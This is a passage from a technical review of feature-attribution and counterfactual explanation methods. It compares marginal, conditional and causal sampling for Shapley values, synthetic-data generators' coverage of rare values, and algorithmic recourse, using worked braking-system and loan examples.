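| TVAE | variational autoencoder | 98.8% | 92.3% | 21% |
| CTGAN | GAN | 100% | 98.1% | 46% |
| PGM | graphical model | 100% | 96.7% | 93% |
| TableDiffusion | diffusion | 69.5% | 45.5% | 25% |
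| GReaT | language model | 89.0% | 73.4% | 0% |

TableDiffusion never generated almost a third of the categories, although TabDDPM, also a diffusion model, generated nearly all of them. The type of model therefore doesn't reliably predict coverage. A model with high coverage can also generate impossible records. PGM reproduced the distribution of each single variable almost exactly, yet nearly all its records had contradictory codes. These contradictions would affect a method that replaces several variables together, but not one that replaces a single variable with marginal draws.

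Some pairs are missing by chance. If a pair occurs once in a million real records, even a perfect generator has a 37% chance of leaving it out of a million generated ones. Escudié and colleagues trained GReaT on only 10,000 records and generated only 10,000, to save computing time, so chance probably affected it most.

The losses can be confined to very rare values. Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*, tested TVAE and CTGAN on credit, census and heart-disease data. TVAE dropped categories that accounted for 0.058% of the credit data and 0.003% of the census data, while CTGAN dropped none. One likely reason is that CTGAN uses "training-by-sampling", which shows the network rare categories more often. *Risk In Context* (2025) describes this step as a way to improve mode coverage. CTGAN also encodes each numerical variable with a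 mixture of Gaussians, which could give stopped cars their own component.

The loss was less visible in numerical variables. Yavo and colleagues estimated how crowded each record's surroundings were from its distance to the 20 nearest real records. In the real heart-disease data, this measure varied about five times as much as in the generated data, which had fewer very dense clusters and isolated records. In the credit and census data, the variance shrank by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Yet some simple classifiers trained on the generated heart-disease data predicted real cases better than classifiers trained on real data. Generated data can therefore pass this common test of usefulness while leaving out unusual cases.

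Other studies found errors in how often generators produce the categories they do cover. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), TabDDPM produced far too many records for two weekdays in a dataset of news articles and too few for several other days. On a dataset of online shoppers, several generators produced too many or too few records from the less common regions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (2025) reports that mode collapse was common among the generators it tested on New York taxi trips.

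Developers sometimes remove rare values on purpose, because a unique job title, for example, could identify a person. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) describes a lending dataset with almost 5,000 job titles in 10,000 records. Before training, the researchers merged all categories that appeared fewer than eight times, almost 98% of the total, into a single "rare" category. An explanation sampled from such a generator could not show how the lending model treats any of the merged job titles.

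Standard quality measures may not reveal these problems. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes a common measure that counts a real record as covered if at least one generated record falls close to it. A single generated moment with a stopped car could then cover many real ones, even if the generated data contained far too few such moments. *CADMA* (2026) gradually moved generated points from six modes into a seventh, and several existing measures of coverage stayed high even after a large share had moved. Convincing samples are not enough to rule out these problems either. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out that a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but gives a poor likelihood to new ones.

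A more direct check for explanations is to compare how often important values appear in the generated data and in the real data, both overall and among cases similar to the one being explained.

### Reweighting, mixing and oversampling

Importance weighting keeps the marginal draws but changes how much each one counts. To estimate a conditional average, an analyst multiplies the output for each draw by

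$$w(x_i) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{-i})}{p(x_i)} = \frac{p(x_{-i} \mid x_i)}{p(x_{-i})}.$$

The second form follows from Bayes' rule and is convenient in the braking example because it requires only the probability of the warning at a given speed. The warning is lit in 91% of the moments when the car ahead is stopped and in 2% of all moments, so a stopped car has a weight of about 45.5. A moving car has a weight of about 0.51. As the number of draws grows, the weighted average-change score converges to the conditional value of 0.5.

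The weights make the estimate noisy, because a few draws carry much of the total. The effective sample size measures the loss as the number of conditional draws that would give about the same precision. As a share of the actual draws, it is

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{1}{0.5^2/0.011 + 0.5^2/0.989} \approx 4.3\%.$$

A thousand marginal draws are therefore worth about 43 conditional ones, and fifty are worth about two.

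Analysts usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights of their draws. This estimate can be misleading because it is highest when the sample has missed the relevant value. In the 58% of fifty-draw samples without a stopped car, all the weights are equal, so the estimate is 50, the maximum.

Weighting also cannot restore a value to which the estimator gives no mass, because that value is never sampled. The Gaussian fitted to the pooled speeds is hardly better, since it produces a stopped car about once in 140 million draws.

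A safer approach is to draw from a mixture of the two distributions,

$$m(x_i) = \alpha\, p(x_i) + (1 - \alpha)\, p(x_i \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of marginal draws. With $\alpha = 0.5$, about a quarter of the sampled cars are stopped, and 11 draws give a 95% chance of seeing one. The unweighted average-change score is 0.26, halfway between the marginal and conditional scores. To recover the conditional score, the analyst weights each draw by $p(x_i \mid x_{-i})/m(x_i)$. These weights can never exceed 2, and the effective sample size is 76% of the draws, compared with 4.3% for purely marginal sampling.

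The mixture also helps if the conditional estimate is inaccurate. If that estimate wrongly rules out stopped cars, the marginal half of the draws can still include them, although it then takes about 540 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one. But weighting the draws with the faulty estimate would give every stopped car a weight of zero. An analyst should therefore also check the unweighted outputs, especially for draws that change the output but receive almost no weight. Some of those draws may be impossible combinations rather than overlooked alternatives, because the marginal half can also produce off-distribution inputs.

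Oversampling addresses the problem earlier, during the estimator's training. The warning is lit in about 200 of 10,000 recorded moments, so a random training batch of 100 moments contains only two of them on average. If oversampling raises that number to 50, the estimator trains on lit warnings far more often. This does not distort the conditional distribution of speeds, because the car is still stopped in half of the oversampled moments, but oversampling stopped cars directly would distort it.

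Yang, Alva and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation*, apply a more elaborate version to a GAN that generates counterfactuals for a given query, such as a person with certain attributes. When trained on census data in the ordinary way, the generator worked reasonably well for married people but failed for widowed people, who make up about 3% of the data. Drawing queries according to the logarithm of their frequency would have included rare ones more often, but Yang and colleagues objected that this distorts the distribution the generator is supposed to learn.

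They used umbrella sampling instead, a technique from molecular simulation. It draws training queries from several overlapping distributions, each biased towards a different part of the range, so that together they cover rare and common values alike. It then gives each biased distribution a weight $w_i$, chosen so that the weighted combination reproduces the original distribution. The weights solve $wM = w$, with

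$$M_{ij} = \left\langle \frac{u_j / w_i}{\sum_k u_k / w_k} \right\rangle_i,$$

where $u_j$ is the function that creates the $j$-th bias and the angle brackets denote an average over the $i$-th biased distribution. The matrix $M$ measures how much the distributions overlap, which shows how their samples fit together.

Yang and colleagues used 8 biased distributions for the census data and 32 for data on home loans. They report that the generator could then approximate the requested distributions for widowed people and for applicants living in office apartments, who make up about 1% of the loan data. The evidence is limited to these two values. Overall, classifiers trained on the generated data performed about as well as those trained on data from an earlier GAN. In the loan data, both sets of classifiers did much worse than those trained on real records.

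Generators can also add synthetic records for rare groups. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) describes using conditional diffusion models to generate more records in regions with little data. Yavo and colleagues repair missing categories after training. They copy the generator, retrain the copy's upper layers on real records with a missing category, and replace some of the most common generated records with records from the retrained copy. This restored every category that TVAE had dropped. By default, the procedure adds ten records per missing category regardless of the category's true frequency, so a restored category may be too common or too rare in the synthetic data.

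All these training methods depend on the real records available for the rare context. If the data contained only four moments with a lit warning, the chance that none of them had a stopped car would be one in sixteen. In that case, oversampling them would only increase the probability that the estimator assigns to the car ahead continuing to move.

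## When is marginal sampling the better choice?

Marginal sampling is best justified when an explanation is about the program itself. Typing a different income into a loan program changes only that number, even if income and occupation are closely related among real applicants. Janzing and colleagues built a causal argument on this fact and concluded that the marginal is the right distribution in principle, not just a convenient approximation to the conditional.

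### The causal argument

Observing a value is different from setting it. A driver who sees the traffic-jam warning light up can infer that the car ahead may well have stopped, but a mechanic who switches the warning on learns nothing about the traffic. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as $do(X = x)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the mean of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, whereas $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the mean among cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$.

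The argument starts from the premise that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. A disease causes its symptoms, but in a diagnostic program the recorded symptoms cause the diagnosis. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers that the program receives. Normally the numbers are copies of the features. If someone overwrites a few of them, those few no longer depend on the features, but the rest are still copies and keep their natural joint distribution. Hence

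$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})], \qquad X_{\text{rest}} \sim p(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

Marginal sampling estimates the average on the right-hand side. That average differs from the one under the product of marginals, because overwriting an applicant's income and age does not change the relation between occupation and address.

The original definition of SHAP used conditional averages, with marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was the correct quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates was therefore a mistake. Practice remains divided. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used version for tree-based models, sample from the marginal by default. But *Computing Conditional Shapley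 Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as standard.

### Credit for variables the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. In the data, the two variables are always equal, and both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
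| Average output, nothing revealed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average output, $x_1$ revealed | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Average output, $x_2$ revealed | $x_2$, which equals $x_1$ | 1/2 |
| Output, both revealed | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | $x_1/2 - 1/4$ | $x_1 - 1/2$ |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | $x_1/2 - 1/4$ | 0 |

When both variables are 1, the output is 1/2 above its average. Conditional sampling splits this difference equally between the two variables, even though changing $x_2$ never changes the output.

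This does not contradict the axiom of the Shapley value that gives zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the axiom applies to the averages $v(S)$, not to the model, and under conditional sampling revealing $x_2$ changes the average. Users of Shapley values often cite a theorem that only one attribution satisfies the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the theorem takes $v$ as given, and that researchers have defined $v$ in many ways. Baseline Shapley takes all missing values from one fixed reference case. Random Baseline Shapley averages over reference cases drawn from a distribution, which is marginal sampling if the distribution is that of the data. Both give zero to a variable that the model does not use, while the conditional version may not.

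Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of the ten variables in the records of 442 diabetes patients. Conditional sampling also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. This was partly an artefact of estimating the conditional distribution by averaging over patients with exactly the same values. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, revealing any one variable identifies the patient, and all ten variables receive equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data produced this result.

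Conditional attributions can be odd even when they are computed from the exact distribution. In another of their examples, the model is $f = 100x + y$ and the data consist of the cases $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ in equal numbers. The attribution of $y$ is about 16 for $(1, 0)$ and about −8 for $(1, 1)$. Raising $y$ raises the output but lowers its attribution, because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$ and is therefore evidence of a high output.

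For a linear model $f = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ with standardised variables that have a correlation of $\rho$, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional Shapley value as

$$\Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\beta_2}{2}\Big)\,x_1 \;-\; \frac{\rho\beta_1}{2}\,x_2$$

for the first variable.

If $\beta_1 = 0$, the model ignores $x_1$, but conditional sampling still gives $x_1$ an attribution of $\rho\beta_2 x_1/2$. Rozenfeld shows that, for two variables, the conditional value is the average of two causal attributions, one assuming that $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the other assuming the reverse. On this reading, conditional sampling treats correlations as causal effects. Rozenfeld therefore rejects it as unsound and regards the defects of marginal sampling, such as poor extrapolation, as practical problems.

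The objection is strong against reading a conditional attribution as a causal effect, but weaker against reading it as how much learning a value changes the expected output, because the second reading needs no causal direction. The defects of marginal sampling are also not purely practical. Rozenfeld's own example of an impossible input is a driver's licence held by someone under 16, and collecting more data would not yield such a case.

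Janzing and colleagues also compared the marginal and conditional distributions on linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone recordings of people's movements. They measured how far each Shapley value was from $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the variable's coefficient, and found that the marginal values were closer. But that expression is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional values.

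### When conditioning leaves nothing to vary

Conditioning on all the other variables can also hide a variable that the model uses. If two standard Gaussian variables have a correlation of $\rho$, knowing one leaves the other with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99. Suppose a model approves a case whenever $x_1$ is above zero, and $x_2$ is 1.5 in this case. Conditional draws of $x_1$ then have a mean of 1.485, and a draw would have to fall more than ten standard deviations below that mean to change the decision, while half of all marginal draws would change it.

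If the two variables are exact copies, the conditional standard deviation is zero. Redrawing either copy alone always returns its actual value, so both appear irrelevant, even if the decision depends entirely on one of them.

The same thing can happen in the braking example. Suppose the car has a second sensor that always reports the same speed for the car ahead, but the braking program does not read it.

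| Score | One sensor | With the unused copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional average-change score of the speed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value of the speed | −0.255 | −0.087 |
| Conditional Shapley value of the copy | – | −0.087 |
| Conditional Shapley value of the warning | 0.245 | 0.163 |
| Marginal average-change score of the speed | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Marginal Shapley value of the speed | −0.010 | −0.010 |
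| Marginal Shapley value of the copy | – | 0 |

With the copy held fixed, conditional sampling never draws a stopped car, so it misses the contextually relevant value. Marginal sampling still draws one about once in ninety attempts. The analyst could recover the conditional score of 0.5 by redrawing both sensor readings together, but would first have to notice that they measure the same thing. When many variables are partly redundant, it may not be obvious which ones to redraw together.

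Some researchers want a score that behaves this way. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, and measures how much the model relies on information that only wealth provides. This measure falls as age becomes a better predictor of wealth. A low score then means that wealth is replaceable, though the model may still use it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a similar asymmetry for scores based on prediction error. A non-zero conditional score implies that the variable carries information about the outcome that the others lack, but a score of zero does not generally imply that it carries no such information.

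The Shapley value avoids the extreme result because it also counts the orders in which a variable comes before its copy. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as distributing the shared information among the redundant variables. However, the attributions then depend on how many copies the analyst includes. In the table, adding the unused sensor lowers the warning's attribution by a third, although the program and its behaviour stay the same.

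Kumar and colleagues prove this for any variable $B$ with an exact copy. Without the copy, half of another variable's attribution comes from its effect when it is revealed first, and half from its effect once $B$ is known. With the copy, the shares are one third and two thirds. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore give different numbers if only one includes a non-sensitive variable that perfectly matches a sensitive one.

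Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two distributions a "catch-22". Conditional sampling requires modeling how the variables depend on each other and deciding which variables to include, while marginal sampling relies on off-distribution inputs. They also do not think a better distribution would solve every problem. If a model multiplies independent variables that all have a mean of zero, every variable receives the same Shapley value under both distributions, no matter how much larger one variable's value is than the others.

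### True to the model or true to the data

A common reply is that the two distributions suit different purposes. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal sampling is true to the model and conditional sampling is true to the data, and tests both on linear models.

For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a variable is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. In their simulation, the model is $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and each variable has a mean of 0 and a value of 1, so the marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld's formula gives them conditional attributions of $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

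Chen and colleagues then trained a model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Marginal sampling gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, while conditional sampling gave it some and reduced the relative importance of the other four variables. The researchers suggest that conditional sampling could help detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive variable, although checking correlations would be another way to find substitutes for that variable.

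To test how true each method is to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from an online lender. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by marginal or conditional Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows almost directly from the formula, because setting a variable to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly the size of its marginal Shapley value, so no other ranking could do better. The test also measures the effect of editing the model's inputs one at a time, whereas an applicant who changed jobs might change several at once.

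Chen and colleagues tested truth to the data on gene-activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 genes' activities plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. Conditional sampling gave credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated gene, and some of those dropped genes were among the 40.

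But marginal sampling did about as well when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated variables. The conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. A scientist who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the sampling distribution. Both methods only find promising genes, since a gene can receive credit when its activity is merely correlated with that of a cause.

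### Interventions on the world

Marginal sampling describes interventions on a program's inputs, but someone may want to know what would happen after an intervention on the things that those inputs describe. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Pearl's notation and apply it to the world. Their average is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

where setting a variable also changes whatever it causes. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature does not alter the season. This lets them divide an attribution into a direct effect, through the variable's own input, and an indirect effect, through other variables that it influences. Marginal sampling can capture only direct effects, so a genetic marker that acts through other inputs receives no credit.

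They compare the three approaches on the model $f = \beta x_2$, which ignores $x_1$. Both variables have mean zero, and the average of $x_2$ for a given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows the attribution of $x_1$ under four causal structures that produce the same data.

| Causal structure | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |
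| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ | $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ |

Neither the marginal nor the conditional value changes with the causal structure. An unused variable has a nonzero causal value only if it influences a variable that the model uses.

Heskes and colleagues applied the method to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal sampling gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. The causal values also credited the season, reflecting that 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

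The method requires users to supply at least a partial causal order and to specify whether the remaining correlations come from common causes or mutual influence, which data alone may not reveal. In the braking example, congestion presumably causes both the warning and the stopped car. Switching on the warning would not stop any cars, so the causal Shapley values would equal the marginal ones, and stopped cars would again carry little weight. The argument for conditioning in this example uses the warning as evidence about the traffic, not as a cause of it.

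Researchers also disagree about how to divide credit along a causal chain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that setting a variable credits it with influence it inherited from its causes. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on each causal link separately. In their example, $x_1$ is random, $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus independent noise, and the output is the larger of the two. For the case $(1, 2)$, they report that causal Shapley values give 3/4 to $x_1$ and 5/4 to $x_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 and 1/2. These figures measure credit from an output of 0, although the average output is 1. If credit is measured from the average, causal Shapley values give 1/4 to $x_1$ and 3/4 to $x_2$, while DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 to each. DAG-SHAP still shifts credit towards $x_1$, but $x_1$ no longer receives more than $x_2$.

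Sometimes the relation between variables is an exact rule that analysts can look up. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses rules from the database behind a model's training data, such as the rule that age determines life stage. In its loan example, the model rejects a 35-year-old applicant, and ordinary marginal sampling ranks life stage as the most important variable. Some of the inputs used for that ranking describe a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever it holds age at 35. The attribution of life stage then drops from 0.23 to zero, and age ranks first.

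Lee and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic model whose output depends only on age for valid inputs but also on life stage for impossible ones. Marginal sampling broke a rule for 31.8% of variable subsets, estimated conditional sampling for 4.8%, and RelShap for none. Only RelShap ranked age first for every case. The test assumes that behaviour on impossible inputs should not count, but this is the point in dispute, because the model does respond to life stage on those inputs.

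RelShap relies on the rules being correct, and Lee and colleagues warn that false rules can appear to hold in a small dataset. RelShap also doesn't by itself account for looser dependencies. If no rule restricts a value, RelShap by default draws it from the marginal, so a lit warning would not make a stopped car any more common in its samples.

### Which question each distribution answers

Marginal sampling is the better choice for finding out which inputs a program responds to, as when debugging, because an input that the program never uses always receives a score of zero. Someone who wants to know what the program's outputs reflect in the world needs to account for the dependencies between variables. For example, a regulator may require demographic parity, meaning that predictions must be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. As the census experiment illustrated,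 a program can violate this requirement even if its marginal score for sex is zero.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) recommend deciding in advance what a score of zero should mean. It could mean that the prediction function never changes with the variable, that the variable adds no information beyond the others, or that intervening on it in the world has no effect on the outcome. They advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless zero means the same thing for each method. Sarpong and Commey likewise ask authors to report how they defined the absence of a variable.

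The causal argument for marginal sampling doesn't settle which population the reference cases should come from. Sundararajan and Najmi's result that unused variables receive zero holds for any distribution of reference cases, so an engineer debugging the braking program could draw reference cases only from moments when the warning was lit. The car is stopped in half of those moments. The Shapley value of the speed is then −0.5, and the unused sensor still receives zero. The warning also receives zero because it is lit in every reference case, so the engineer would need a different reference population to find out whether the program responds to it.

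## What should a single counterfactual hold fixed?

Methods that search for one altered input, rather than averaging over samples, must still decide which values belong together. If a method raises a loan applicant's income, for example, the applicant's savings and credit history may or may not stay the same. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers argue in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) that the core problem is which values should accompany the change. A method can keep the other variables at their actual values, draw them from people who share the characteristics that the applicant cannot change, let them respond to the new income, or work out what would have had to be different earlier for the income to be higher.

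### One applicant, three target incomes

Suppose a lender grants a loan if income plus twice savings is at least 105, with all amounts in thousands. Savings follow the equation

$$\text{savings} = 0.3 \times \text{income} + \text{personal term},$$

where the personal term covers everything about a person's savings that income does not explain. It averages zero at every income. One applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 12. The average at that income is 15, so this applicant's personal term is −3. The lender refuses the loan, because 50 + 2 × 12 is only 74.

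If savings stay at 12, the applicant needs an income of 81. If savings take their average value at the new income, the condition becomes 1.6 × income ≥ 105, and the applicant needs 65.6. If savings rise with income but the personal term stays at −3, the condition is 1.6 × income − 6 ≥ 105, and the applicant needs 69.4.

| What accompanies the higher income | Advised income | Savings assumed | Savings this applicant would have | Actual score |
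|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings stay at 12 | 81 | 12 | 21.3 | 123.6 |
| Average savings at the new income | 65.6 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 99 |
| Savings rise, personal term stays at −3 | 69.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 105 |

An applicant who aims for 81 earns 11.6 more than necessary, and one who aims for 65.6 is refused again. The average is correct for people who earn 65.6, but it does not account for what we can infer about this applicant from their current savings. Conditioning on current savings as well would not help, because it would describe people who earn 65.6 and have saved only 12, whose personal terms are about −7.7. A conditional distribution over a population therefore differs from a counterfactual for one of its members.

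### Acting on the advice

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example like the one above, in which an applicant has a salary of \$75,000 and a bank balance of \$25,000. A search that changes one variable and keeps the other fixed recommends a salary of \$100,000 or a balance of \$30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to \$85,000 also adds \$3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together are enough to reverse the decision.

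Their method treats each recommended action as an intervention and follows its effects. It first works out the personal terms from the applicant's actual data, then sets the chosen variables to new values, and finally recomputes everything downstream. When the personal terms simply add to the equations, a variable that the applicant leaves alone takes the value

$$x_i' = x_i + f_i(\text{new causes}) - f_i(\text{actual causes}),$$

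where $f_i$ is the equation for $x_i$ without its personal term. For savings at an income of 69.4, this gives 12 + 0.3 × 19.4, or 17.8. (Causal Shapley values also let effects follow a changed cause, but they average over the population.)

Ignoring the effects of a change wastes effort in the loan example, but it can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at a higher altitude. But the temperature falls by about a degree for every 100 metres of altitude, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing only the variables named in an ordinary counterfactual guarantees the promised result only if those variables affect no others.

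The researchers compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data for 50 people whom a model had classified as risky. Advice that ignored causal effects required changes that were on average 39% larger with a logistic regression and 65% larger with a decision tree. Under that advice, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would apply a year later for \$800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. The causal method could not do worse, because it searches a set of actions that includes the other method's advice. The size of its advantage depends on the causal equations, which the researchers fitted by linear regression.

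The causal view also distinguishes features that people cannot change from those they can change only indirectly. Nobody can change their race, so a method should rule out any action that would alter it. A person cannot set their credit score directly, but it may rise when their income does, and a method that holds the score fixed would miss that effect.

How a method models an action matters too. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 60 and a gift of 7.5 from relatives. The saving habit continues, so savings reach 15 + 7.5, and the score is exactly 105. A method that models the gift by setting savings to 19.5 (the current 12 plus 7.5) disconnects savings from income, so it predicts a score of 99 and a refusal.

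### When nobody knows the equations

The answer of 69.4 assumes that someone who saves 3 less than average now would still save 3 less than average at a higher income. Suppose instead that the personal term changes sign above an income of 55, so that people who save less than average on a low income save more than average on a high one. This applicant would then need only 61.9. If personal terms are symmetric around zero, the two assumptions imply the same distribution of savings at every income, so even an experiment that assigned incomes at random could not distinguish them. That would require seeing the same person at both incomes under otherwise identical conditions.

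Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, use a similar pair of models to prove that if an action affects other variables, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee that it will work unless the true equations are known. They propose two methods for cases where only the causal graph is known, meaning which variables affect which.

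One approach keeps the individual's personal terms but uses Gaussian processes to average over many plausible equations. The other estimates what would happen on average to similar people. It keeps the values that the action cannot affect and draws the rest from their distributions given their causes. In the loan example, this is the calculation with average savings, but a cautious adviser can add a safety margin. If personal terms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, an income of 73.1 would be enough for about 98% of people, though most of them, including this applicant, would then earn more than they needed to.

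These approaches were tested on a simulated loan dataset with seven variables and known true equations. In the table, success means the advice led to approval, and cost is the size of the recommended changes.

| Basis of the advice | Success, logistic regression | Cost | Success, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| This person, true equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% |
| This person, fitted linear equations | 19% | 15.4 | 94% |
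| This person, fitted kernel regression | 41% | 15.6 | 92% |
| This person, Gaussian processes | 100% | 18.0 | 100% |
| Similar people, true equations | 93% | 22.0 | 98% |
| Similar people, fitted autoencoders | 94% | 23.7 | 100% |

Even with the true equations, advice based on similar people failed for 7% of applicants judged by the logistic regression, and it required larger changes. The fitted linear and kernel equations did poorly partly because their advice placed applicants close to the decision boundary, where a small error can cause a refusal. The Gaussian-process and similar-people methods included a safety margin, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging over equations.

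According to Karimi and colleagues, whether individual advice is better depends on what the background terms represent. If the applicant saves little out of habit, the −3 will probably persist and the advice should include it. If the −3 reflects a one-off car repair, next year's term may be quite different, and the distribution among similar people is a better guide.

### Tracing a change back to earlier causes

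A counterfactual can also start from an effect. Suppose the applicant asks what would have happened with savings of 18. If the extra 6 came from a gift, income would still be 50, and the score of 86 would be too low for approval. But savings of 18 might also mean that the applicant earned more. If the personal term stayed at −3, income would have to be 70, and the lender would approve the loan with a score of 106.

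The second reading is a backtracking counterfactual. It keeps the causal equations intact and changes the background conditions, which here are the applicant's income and personal term. An interventional counterfactual keeps the background conditions and overrides an equation. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers work through both readings for the equations

$$X = U_X, \qquad Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = X + Y + U_Z,$$

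where the background terms $U$ are independent standard normal variables. In the actual case, $X = 1$, $Y = 2$ and $Z = 2$, which means that the background terms are 1, 1 and −1. The table shows what $X$ and $Z$ would be if $Y$ were 3.

| Reading | $X$ | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases where $Y = 3$ | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average if someone set $Y$ to 3 in every case | 0 | 3 |
| This case, if someone set $Y$ to 3 | 1 | 3 |
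| Backtracking, only $U_Y$ changes | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking, only $U_X$ changes | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking, both change equally | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The conditional average and the last row have the same value for $X$ but different values for $Z$. In the actual case, $Z$ was 1 lower than its causes implied, and the conditional average does not account for this.

Backtracking has many solutions, so it needs a rule for weighing them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a distribution $P_B(u^* \mid u)$, which gives the probability of each alternative background $u^*$ given the actual background $u$. One option is a normal distribution centred on the actual values. In the loan example, with standard deviations of 10 for income and 3 for the personal term, the most likely alternative given savings of 18 is an income of 60 and a personal term of 0, and the probability of approval is about 10%. Doubling the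 standard deviation for income raises the most likely income to 66 and the probability of approval to 37%.

At one extreme, the alternative background does not depend on the actual one, so $P_B(u^* \mid u) = P(u^*)$, and backtracking gives the ordinary conditional distribution. Conditional sampling is therefore a form of backtracking that keeps nothing about the individual except the values it conditions on.

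The two approaches also share some limitations. If two variables $X$ and $Y$ are always equal, neither backtracking nor a conditional draw can produce a case in which they differ. Backtracking also gives the same answers whether $X$ causes $Y$, $Y$ causes $X$, or something else causes both, so it cannot always distinguish a cause from its effect.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) suggests a way between the two readings by showing that fixing a suitable set of variables is enough to turn an analysis that allows backtracking into one that forbids it. In *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, De Aguas and Jullum (2026) let the analyst choose which background terms may change, a set they call the scope. In the loan example, a scope containing only income gives an income of 70 for savings of 18, while a scope containing only the personal term leaves income at 50. A scope containing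 neither cannot produce savings of 18.

Letting only one variable's background term change does not keep the other variables at their actual values. One application of the method used census data and a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000. When only the background term for education could change, education rose in 99.6% of the alternatives with a high predicted income. Working hours also rose in 77% of them, and occupation changed in 63%, because both respond to education in the fitted equations.

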